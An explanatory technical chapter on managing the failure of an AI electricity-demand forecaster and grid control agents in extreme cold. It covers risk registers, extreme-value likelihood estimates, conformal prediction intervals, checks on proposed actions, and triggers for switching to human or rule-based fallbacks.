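A *risk register* lists an organisation's risks in a fixed format, usually with one person responsible for each. The entry below is for the invented utility from the earlier examples. The utility's demand model is a decision tree trained on data that stop at −8 °C, and demand rises by 400 megawatts for each degree the temperature falls.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
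| Cause | Several hours colder than −8 °C |
| Failure mode | The forecast stops rising and is 400 MW too low for each further degree |
| Consequence | At −16 °C and with 2,000 MW of plants frozen, a shortfall of 2,700 MW before emergency measures |
| Likelihood | Reserve runs out once in roughly 18 to 42 winters; no reliable figure for a night of −16 °C |
| Existing barriers | Reserve of 2,500 MW; imports of up to 1,000 MW; agreed cutbacks of 900 MW; public appeal worth 300 MW; manual correction by forecasters |
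| Owner | Head of system operations |

The risk's owner should be someone who can act on it during a cold spell, such as the head of system operations, who can order more plants to start and can require the data scientists to report the model's temperature limits before each winter. If the utility classifies the risk as an AI failure, it will probably go to the data science team, which can retrain the model in summer but can't buy reserve capacity during a cold spell. If the utility classifies it as a cold-weather risk, the owner may be a winter-preparedness manager who checks heaters and fuel tanks but has never looked at the forecasting model.

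The entry should also note which barriers the same freeze could weaken, because an assessor who credits every barrier at full value assumes that the cold affects only the model.

Each scheme gives this entry a different label and leaves different information for the utility to add.

| Scheme | Label | What the utility still has to add |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Energy, 2024 | Unintentional failure: extrapolation | How often the cold occurs; frozen plants |
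| DHS, 2024 | Failure in design or implementation | The same, and whether anyone was at fault |
| NIST guide, 2012 | Environmental source and structural failure | The size of the supply shortfall |
| Critical entities directive | Natural hazard to an essential service | The model's part in the disruption |
| Risk-preparedness regulation | Rare and extreme natural hazard | The forecast error, as part of the scenario |
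| NERC standards | Extreme cold | A test of the model at that temperature |
| EU AI Act | Lack of robustness, if the forecaster is a safety component at all | How often the cold occurs; other barriers |

All of these labels are correct, so the most practical solution is to use one scheme for the main heading and record the others as tags. A search for either "extreme cold" or "extrapolation" then finds the same entry. The hazard is the better main heading because it keeps the frozen plants, lost data and failed forecast together. An AI heading would group the forecaster with chatbots and cyberattacks unrelated to the weather.

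### Likelihood without a precedent

The likelihood in the entry depends on how often cold spells occur, whether the model fails during them, and whether the barriers hold. The model's failure is the easiest of these to estimate, because a utility can test for it by withholding cold spells from the training data. For a decision tree, the result is practically certain before the test.

Suppose the utility has temperature records for 60 winters, and the temperature never fell to −16 °C on any night. The probability of such a night could still be above zero. If it were 4.9% per winter, 60 winters would pass without one about 5% of the time. The records alone therefore can't rule out one such night every 20 winters or so, nor can they show that one will ever happen.

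Statisticians can go further by fitting a curve to the coldest hour of each winter and extending it beyond the record. They commonly use the *generalised extreme value distribution*. If y is the number of degrees below zero, the probability that a winter gets at least that cold is

1 − exp(−[1 + ξ(y − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ))

Here μ is close to the coldest hour of a typical winter, σ describes how much winters differ, and ξ controls how quickly the probability falls as the cold becomes more extreme. When ξ is zero, the bracket with its exponent becomes e^(−(y − μ)/σ). If μ = 4 and σ = 2, the estimated probability of extreme cold differs greatly depending on whether ξ is 0.1, 0 or −0.1, and sixty winters are too few to tell reliably which value is right.

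| Coldest hour of the winter | ξ = 0.1 | ξ = 0 | ξ = −0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −9.25 °C or colder | 1 winter in 11 | 1 in 14 | 1 in 22 |
| −14.25 °C or colder | 1 in 63 | 1 in 170 | 1 in 1,300 |
| −16 °C or colder | 1 in 110 | 1 in 400 | 1 in 9,500 |

The estimates differ by a factor of two for −9.25 °C, which is only a little colder than the training data, and by a factor of more than 80 for −16 °C. A risk register that listed −16 °C as "once in 400 winters" would be more precise than the data can support.

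The reserve runs out at the two milder temperatures. With all plants running, the forecast error uses up the 2,500 megawatts of reserve at −14.25 °C, which is 6.25 degrees below −8 °C. If 2,000 megawatts of plants have frozen, the error uses up the remaining 500 megawatts at −9.25 °C, only 1.25 degrees below −8 °C. Assuming the plants freeze in half of the winters that reach −9.25 °C, however much colder it gets, the reserve runs out once in 18 winters if ξ is 0.1 and once in 42 if ξ is −0.1, which is the range in the register.

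That range is narrow only because the assumption about the plants is held fixed. With ξ at zero, the reserve would run out once in 14 winters if the plants always froze and once in 170 if they never did. The utility would therefore learn more from studying how its plants behave at −10 °C than from improving the curve for temperatures nobody has recorded. It would also do better to define the event as "reserve exhausted" than as "record cold", because the reserve can start running out in conditions close to those it has data for.

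The calculation still has weak points. It assumes that the climate of the past 60 winters will continue, although warming should make severe cold rarer. It covers only the coldest hour, but a long freeze can deplete fuel supplies and exhaust staff without setting a temperature record. It also can't include combinations of conditions that nobody has thought of.

Many organisations score a threat's likelihood and harm from 1 to 5 and multiply the two scores. A disaster expected once in thousands of winters gets 1 × 5 = 5 points, the same as a trivial fault that occurs every week. An unprecedented storm will almost always get the lowest likelihood score, so it ranks in the middle of the list or lower, even when little is known about how often such storms occur.

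For the most extreme cases, a utility can test a fixed scenario regardless of its likelihood, as TPL-008 requires grid planners to do. The utility assumes a night of −16 °C and calculates whether the forecast, reserve and other barriers would keep customers supplied. The test identifies which barrier fails first, but it doesn't show how much money the risk deserves compared with others, so the utility still needs the rough frequencies for its budget. The register entry should record the result and its date, and the owner should repeat the test whenever a new model is introduced, the reserve changes or a winter includes an hour colder than −8 °C.

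## Building in safeguards and deciding when to stop trusting the model

Reserve, imports and agreed cutbacks protect customers from a bad forecast, whatever produced it. A utility can also build safeguards into and around the AI system. It can prepare the model for extremes before use, correct the model's input measurements, calculate how uncertain the model's output is, check the actions the model proposes, and switch to a fallback when staff no longer trust the model. A storm can weaken these safeguards too, so the utility has to know the conditions in which each one stops working.

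### Training on simulated extremes

A utility with no record of a night at −16 °C can calculate what demand might be and add the result to the training data. The decision tree from the earlier examples was trained on data that stop at −8 °C, and its forecast for −16 °C is 3,200 megawatts too low. Engineers could simulate nights down to −16 °C by assuming that demand rises by 400 megawatts per degree of cooling. If that assumption is right, the error almost disappears. Otherwise, the tree makes the same errors as the linear model did earlier, with a forecast 1,200 megawatts too low if backup heaters make demand rise faster, or 1,600 too high if demand stops rising at −12 °C.

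The tree has learned what the engineers assumed about customers' behavior. More nights from the same simulator can't show whether that assumption is wrong, so the test still needs real cold spells withheld from training. The simulated nights also help only within the range of temperatures they cover. At −20 °C the tree's prediction would again be 1,600 megawatts too low, even with the right slope.

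Someone also has to decide which simulated failures occur together. In *Preventive Energy Management for Distribution Systems Under Uncertain Events*, Anam, Vu and Zhang (2024) trained control agents on an imaginary ship's power system and a modified 30-bus test network, giving each component an assumed probability of failure. The agents learned to set generators and batteries and choose which loads to supply, aiming to reduce the average loss in the worst scenarios. Because n components can be working or broken in 2ⁿ combinations, the researchers discarded very unlikely scenarios, which for the ship were those with a probability below 0.0005.

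The ship's 14 power converters had failure probabilities between 2.5% and 7.5%. If the scenarios cover only these converters, and they fail independently, the cut-off removes every scenario in which three or more fail. Together, those scenarios have a probability of about 3%, so an agent that should prepare for the worst 5% of cases would train without most of those cases. In a real storm, three failures at once would be more likely than under independence, because the failures share a cause.

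Anam and colleagues also gave the same failure probabilities to an ordinary optimisation program. It supplied slightly more load than the agent but took longer, at 7.1 seconds against the agent's 1.4 on the ship and 15.2 against 1.9 on the 30-bus network. A 13-second difference hardly matters for a plan that covers the next 24 hours. The difference might matter more on a grid with thousands of buses, but the researchers list scalability as a limitation of their method.

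### Combining learned models with physical equations

A *hybrid model* uses a physical equation for the part of the problem that engineers understand and a learned model for the rest. For demand, it might be

forecast = physical estimate + learned correction

The physical estimate covers heating and is calculated from the heat that buildings lose. The correction covers patterns such as working hours and holidays. If a decision tree supplies the correction, the correction still levels off below −8 °C, but the physical estimate keeps rising as the temperature falls. Unlike a tree trained on simulated nights, the hybrid can extrapolate to any temperature. If the equation has the wrong slope, though, the forecast is off by as much as it would be with an equally wrong simulator. The utility can also cap the correction, for example at the largest value it reached in tests, so that strange inputs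 can't push the forecast far from the physical estimate.

In a model of the network, the power entering each bus must equal the power leaving it. Engineers can penalise a control agent during training whenever it breaks this rule, but Anam and colleagues point out that a learned model always has some error, so penalties alone don't guarantee an exact balance. They therefore passed the agent's settings to a power-flow calculation, in which the supply at one chosen bus adjusts to cover the remaining difference. They also used the energy left in each battery to calculate how much it could charge or discharge in the next step.

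This guarantees a balance in the calculation, but on a real grid the generator that is supposed to cover the difference may be unable to, for example because a freeze has put it out of service. The equations hold in any weather, but they give wrong flows if the list of connected lines is wrong.

### Correcting poor measurements

*Data assimilation* corrects a running estimate with each new observation. State estimation, in its standard form, works out the grid's voltages from the readings of one moment. Data assimilation also uses what earlier readings implied. In the simplest case, with one quantity,

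new estimate = forecast + K × (measurement − forecast)

K = P / (P + R)

where P is the square of the forecast's typical error and R is the square of the measurement's. Suppose the forecast for a town is 500 megawatts, with a typical error of 30, and a meter reads 560, with a typical error of 40. K is then 900/2,500, or 0.36, and the new estimate is about 522 megawatts. Its typical error is 24, smaller than that of either source. The new estimate becomes the starting point for the next forecast.

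In *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty*, Hu, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether such a correction helps a control agent. Their simulated network had 36 substations, 59 lines, 22 generators and one large battery. They tracked 50 versions of the load estimate instead of one, which allows for nonlinear relations between load and measurement.

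They trained five agents with the true loads, then stopped their training. Each agent ran the same scenarios three times, once with an uncorrected load forecast, once with the corrected estimate and once with the true loads. Each run could last up to 3,000 five-minute steps, or about ten days. The score added points for each completed step and deducted points for overloads, lost lines and heavy battery use. In a second test, the researchers made the swings in load 40% larger than in training.

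| Load data given to the agents | Score with normal swings | Score with larger swings | Full runs with larger swings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected forecast | 2,769 | 2,473 | 45 of 50 |
| Corrected estimate | 2,859 | 2,751 | 48 of 50 |
| True loads | 2,913 | 2,809 | 49 of 50 |

The correction raised the score by about 3% in normal conditions and 11% with the larger swings. The second test included additional scenarios, but the gain also grew in the scenarios that both tests share, from 90 points to 206. The correction reduced the load error by similar amounts in both tests (24% and 26%), but the remaining error's effect on the score changed. The 50 runs in the second test came from only ten load scenarios, but the corrected data gave a higher average score in nine of them.

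The network was much simpler than a real one. The simulator had no voltage or frequency problems, all loads were synthetic, and the agents knew the output of wind and solar farms exactly. The second test changed only the size of the load swings, with no missing readings or storm damage to the network. The result is good evidence that correcting noisy load data helps a trained agent, but it doesn't show that the correction would work with the data an ice storm produces.

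A frozen reading is a particular problem because the correction treats it as a new measurement. Suppose a substation's true load is 600 megawatts but its meter is stuck at 500, and K stays at 0.36. If the estimate starts at the correct 600 and the forecast predicts no change, five readings pull it down to 511. The utility therefore has to detect stuck values first, for instance by flagging any reading that repeats exactly for several steps, and set K to zero for them. The estimate then relies on the forecast alone, and its uncertainty should grow until valid readings return.

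### Prediction intervals in unfamiliar weather

Even if a model's output can't be made accurate, operators may still benefit from knowing how wrong it could be. *Conformal prediction* turns a model's past errors into a prediction interval. Suppose a utility has 500 forecast errors from hours that it didn't use for training. It sorts them from smallest to largest, ignoring sign, and takes the 450th. The new forecast plus or minus that error should contain the actual demand about 90% of the time, provided the new hour is like the past ones. Hours in a record freeze are not, so the 90% figure may not hold for them.

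In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) used AI weather forecasts to predict power outages in 2,491 US counties. Their 90% intervals for outage severity covered 86.1% of cases in 2024, but only 47.6% of those caused by tropical cyclones. They based the intervals on prediction errors from 2023, which had only 448 records of tropical cyclone outages (one per county and six-hour period), compared with 1,783 in 2024.

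Calculating a separate interval for each type of hazard raised the coverage for tropical cyclones to 79.2% and made the intervals 11% wider on average. The hazard labels came from reports compiled after each storm, so a utility couldn't have used this method at the time. Golkar and colleagues suggest using labels based on the weather forecast instead, but they didn't test this. They also found that adding errors from the training year lowered overall coverage to 79.1%, because a model makes smaller errors on data it has already seen.

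Demand forecasts have a milder version of the same problem. *Valid and Efficient Split Conformal Regression for Time Series* (2026) built 90% intervals around the day-ahead demand forecasts of New York's grid operator. Coverage with one of the methods ranged from 83.3% in 2016 to 93.4% in 2019. For wind power, *Hybrid Semantic Context-Enhanced Ensemble Learning for Wind Power Ramp-Event Forecasting* (2026) warns that good coverage over a whole test set doesn't guarantee good coverage while output is rising or falling sharply.

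*Rigorous uncertainty quantification of probabilistic AI weather forecasts with conformal prediction* (2026) reports that conformal prediction improved the coverage of AI weather forecasts at the vast majority of locations. For some forecasts, such as one model's near-surface temperatures, it helped more in extreme weather than in typical weather, partly because the original intervals were worse for extremes and left more to correct. A large improvement therefore doesn't mean that coverage reached 90%.

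### An interval that adapts

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, proposed a rule that adjusts the interval after every outcome:

a(t+1) = a(t) + g(a* − miss)

Here a is the miss rate that the interval currently allows, a* is the target rate, and g is the step size. *Miss* is 1 if the outcome fell outside the interval and 0 otherwise. A miss lowers a, which widens the next interval, and a hit slightly raises a.

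With a target of 0.1 and a step size of 0.05, each miss lowers a by 0.045 and each hit raises it by 0.005. The table shows three misses in a row, using the same 500 past errors.

| Point in time | a | Past error that sets the interval |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1 | 450th of 500 |
| After one miss | 0.055 | 473rd |
| After two misses | 0.01 | 495th |
| After three misses | −0.035 | None; the interval is infinite |

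When a falls below zero, no finite interval is left, because the rule can only set the interval's width to an error the model has already made. Suppose the largest of the 500 past errors was 2,000 megawatts, and on a very cold day the forecast is 3,200 megawatts too low in every hour. Every finite interval then misses. After the third miss, the interval is infinite for seven hours. These hours count as hits and slowly raise a to zero, where the interval is as wide as the largest past error and misses again.

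Gibbs and Candès used a much smaller step of 0.005 in their experiments, because large steps make the intervals fluctuate. The two step sizes would fail in different ways on the cold day.

| Step size | Hours missed | Hours with an infinite interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 5 | 19 |
| 0.005 | 23 | 1 |

Neither would give the operator a useful interval at any hour of the day. The example even assumes that each hour's outcome is known before the next interval is due, but with a day-ahead forecast, the utility calculates all 24 intervals before the first miss.

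None of this contradicts the rule's mathematical guarantee, which holds for any sequence of data:

|average miss rate − a*| ≤ (max(a₁, 1 − a₁) + g) / (T × g)

where a₁ is the starting value of a and T is the number of forecasts. With a step size of 0.005, the limit for a year of hourly forecasts is about 2 percentage points, so the miss rate must lie between roughly 8% and 12%. For a single day the limit is over 700 percentage points, which rules nothing out. A year with a 10% miss rate has 876 missed hours, and every hour of a three-day storm can be among them.

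### Whether a better rule would help

In a follow-up, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès report that their original rule can be slow to adapt to abrupt changes. Later variants adjust the step size automatically. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) tested one of them, DtACI, on half-hourly electricity demand in New South Wales. Its intervals covered 93.9% of outcomes but missed up to six in a row. A minority of the intervals were infinitely wide, which made the average width infinite, though the median width was ordinary. The other five methods had finite average widths, and one never missed twice in a row. The choice of method therefore matters, at least for demand data not selected for extreme weather.

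Forcing the long-run average very close to its target has its own drawback. If misses are independent and occur 10% of the time, chance alone typically moves the yearly total by about 28 in either direction. A rule that keeps the total closer than that has to widen or narrow intervals to compensate for luck. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, prove that this trade-off begins when the permitted deviation in the average shrinks faster than 1/√T. With a constant step size, the adaptive rule's permitted deviation does shrink faster than that, so its coverage keeps fluctuating from hour to hour even when the data are stable. Shrinking the steps over time makes coverage steadier, but once the steps are tiny, the rule will react slowly to the next storm.

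*Anytime Valid Conformal Prediction on Streaming Time Series* (2026) proves that for any method that always gives finite intervals, there is some sudden shift after which the next interval almost certainly misses the true value. A useful interval for a storm therefore needs an assumption about how large the errors can get. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) bases this assumption on extreme value statistics, and its intervals stay finite at a 99.99% level, where the classical interval is infinite. But the method has to extend a curve beyond the largest recorded error, and as with estimating the frequency of a −16 °C night, a small change in the curve's shape can make a very large difference to the result.

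An infinite interval is still worth showing to operators. It gives no information about demand, but it means the model is making errors larger than almost any in its record, which is a reason to switch to a fallback.

### Checking an action before it reaches the grid

A control agent can do harm within minutes, so a utility needs to test each action before carrying it out. The check can run in four steps:

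1. Compare the action with hard limits, such as how fast a generator can change its output and which switches the agent may never touch.
2. Calculate the power flow that would result and reject the action if any line or voltage would be outside its limits.
3. If time allows, repeat the calculation with each important line removed, as in the N-1 check.
4. If the action fails, test the agent's next choice. If none passes, hand the decision to a rule-based controller or an operator.

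If the power-flow calculation finds no solution, the check should reject the action. This can block a good action, because the calculation sometimes misses a solution that exists. Doing nothing isn't always safe either, so step 4 needs a real alternative. The calculation also shows only where the grid would settle, not whether it would survive the first seconds after the action. And because the check considers one action at a time, a series of switching actions that are each safe can leave the grid in an unusual layout with little spare capacity. Limiting how far the agent may depart from the normal layout reduces this risk.

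The check fails if its model of the grid is out of date. Suppose three identical lines, each with a limit of 400 megawatts, bring 750 megawatts to a city, and the agent wants to open one of them to relieve a problem elsewhere. The check calculates that the other two would carry 375 megawatts each, so it approves the action. But ice has already brought down one of the three, and the grid model still lists it as connected. Opening one of the remaining two would leave a single line carrying 750 megawatts, 88% above its limit. That line would soon trip, and the city would lose its supply.

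Outdated limits have the same effect. If heat has lowered the true limit by 16%, to 336 megawatts, two lines carrying 375 megawatts each are overloaded even though they pass the check.

Comparing the model's power flows with measured flows can reveal that a line is down. The model assumes three lines are in service and calculates 250 megawatts on each, while the meters show 375 on two lines and nothing on the third. But if the readings froze before the line fell, they still show 250 on each line and match the model. Because the agent and its check then rely on the same stale readings, the utility needs at least one source of information that doesn't pass through the same data link, such as a reading from the other end of the line or a call from a repair crew.

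### What the joint guidance recommends

CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance from nine security agencies in seven countries, covers the computers that control physical equipment in power grids and other infrastructure. The guidance is voluntary and reports no test results. Although its main subject is security, much of its advice also applies to storms.

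The guidance warns of *model drift*, in which a model becomes less accurate as it receives data unlike those it was trained on. It advises operators to monitor inputs and outputs and set their own thresholds for returning to a system without AI. It also advises limiting active control by AI without human involvement, because problems can escalate before anyone notices them. Language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", partly because they can invent plausible but false information. Under this advice, an alarm assistant could summarise alarms in a storm, but it shouldn't decide which ones to hide from the operator.

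Some of the questions that CISA wants operators to ask their suppliers are also useful for storm planning. One is whether the product can run on the utility's own premises without a constant internet connection. Ice can cut the link to a forecasting service in a distant data centre even when the service itself is working. Another is under what conditions the operator can switch an AI feature off.

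Monitoring for drift may miss a failure during a storm, because a monthly average can look good despite one very bad day. The utility also needs faster triggers.

### When to switch to the fallback

The invented utility might use triggers like these, with the straight line through temperature and demand as its fallback forecast:

| Trigger | Example threshold | What takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Weather near the edge of the training data | Forecast low of −5 °C or colder | Straight-line forecast, corrected by staff |
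| Repeated misses | Three in a row | Straight-line forecast and extra reserve |
| Stale readings | All values from one substation unchanged for 15 minutes | The agent only recommends actions |
| Wrong grid model | Calculated and measured flows on a major line differ by more than 10% | Operators, using direct readings |
| Rejected actions | Three in a row | Rule-based controller |

The temperature trigger is the most valuable because it can act a day or more ahead, while there is still time to bring slow-starting power stations online. A trigger based on misses reacts only after the forecast has been wrong for three hours. The example sets the temperature trigger at −5 °C, although the training data reach −8 °C, because a forecast of extreme cold can be three degrees too warm.

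The fallback has to be able to run the grid. In the simulator that Hu and colleagues used to train their agents, a controller that did nothing kept the grid running for only 32 steps on average, or less than three hours. Switching off an agent without replacing it would have caused the failure that the shutdown was meant to prevent. A simple rule that matched generation to the true load and kept the battery near half full completed all five of its runs and averaged 2,952 points, slightly more than the learned agents scored with true loads. The researchers didn't report how the rule performs with uncorrected data, so it may be less dependable in a storm than it was in these runs.

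A fallback can also fail for the same reason as the AI system. A straight-line forecast offers no protection if it takes its temperatures from the same broken weather feed, so the utility should give the fallback a separate source of weather data and test it every autumn.

### The cost of false alarms

Suppose that in ordinary hours the straight line's error is 200 megawatts larger than the learned model's, and that in storms it is 300 megawatts smaller. Let p be the probability that a storm really follows the alarm, and c the cost of a megawatt of error in a storm compared with an ordinary hour. Switching to the straight line is worthwhile if

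p × 300 × c > (1 − p) × 200

If an error does as much harm in a storm as at other times, at least 40% of alarms have to be right. If it does ten times as much harm in a storm, just over 6% is enough. A utility can therefore accept many false alarms when it uses the model for forecasting.

That calculation leaves out the effect of false alarms on operators. CISA warns that false alarms distract operators and can lead to further mistakes, and advises comparing the number of false alarms with the number of real events. If 15 of 16 alarms are false, operators may learn to ignore the real one too. An alarm that only changes the source of a forecast and shows a short notice on the screen can be sensitive, but one that interrupts an operator or removes an agent from control should be right much more often.

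Three misses in a row is a fairly demanding trigger when the interval adapts, because each miss widens the interval. If a starts at 0.1, the step size is 0.05 and errors are independent, the chance of three consecutive misses is 0.1 × 0.055 × 0.01. That is about one false alarm in two years of hourly forecasts, compared with nearly nine a year with a fixed interval. Real errors tend to persist from one hour to the next, so alarms will be more frequent than this, but some will point to genuine problems.

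### Handing over in a storm

The triggers that depend on data or damage are most likely to fire when the control room is busiest. An operator who takes over from an agent must first find out which switches it has moved and why, while hundreds of other alarms arrive. In the Texas freeze of 2021, operators had nine minutes to raise the frequency. If finding out what the agent did takes longer than that, the handover could cause a blackout.

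The utility can reduce this danger by handing control to operators early. If a storm is due at midnight, the agent can switch from acting to recommending in the afternoon, while the grid is still normal and operators have time to learn its current layout and bring in extra staff for the night. However, operators then do without automatic control in some storms that turn out to be mild, and in storms that the agent might have handled better. Where no one can react in time, the fallback should be an automatic rule that engineers have tested. CISA accepts either traditional automation or manual operation as a fallback.

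Someone also needs clear authority to decide. One workable arrangement is that an automatic trigger or any operator on shift can switch the AI system off, but only the head of system operations can switch it back on. An operator who needs permission to switch it off may act too late. The utility should also promise not to blame anyone for switching it off unnecessarily, since the formula above shows that many such decisions are justified.

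### Staying in practice

CISA warns that people who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and recommends training them to check its output against other sensors. Practicing in good weather adds little forecast error. If the utility uses the straight-line forecast on one day each month, and the error is 200 megawatts larger on those days, its average error over the year rises by less than 7 megawatts. Forecasters can also write down their own estimates before they see the model's. This keeps them in practice and produces a record of whether their corrections help.

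Experience on calm days doesn't prepare operators for a storm, so they also need simulator exercises with frozen readings, a wrong grid model and an agent that stops in the middle of a series of switching operations. The exercises should measure how long operators take to regain a correct picture of the grid. The utility can then use that time to decide how early the agent should hand control to them.

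### When the model may return

Bringing the model back requires more than milder weather. After an outage, reconnected heaters all start at once, so demand doesn't follow its usual pattern. Many forecasting models also use the previous day's demand as an input, which still includes the outage for a day after the last customers regain power. Before a control agent resumes, engineers have to confirm that its readings are live and that its record of lines and switches matches the repaired grid.

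A finite prediction interval isn't evidence of recovery either. In the adaptive rule, infinite intervals count as hits and raise a back above zero, which makes the interval finite again even if the forecast hasn't improved. A better test is to run the model in the background without using its output. The utility could require the model to have smaller errors than the fallback for three days, and an agent's proposals to pass every check over the same period. The threshold for return should also be stricter than the one for switching off, so that the model doesn't switch on and off repeatedly on a night near the threshold. If the model is switched off at −5 °C, it might return only after the forecast has stayed above −2 °C for a full day.

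Engineers can also use data from the storm to retrain the model. Before they do, they should mark the hours when customers were disconnected, so that the model doesn't learn that demand falls in extreme cold. The retrained model is a new model, so it has to pass the tests on withheld events again before anyone relies on it.
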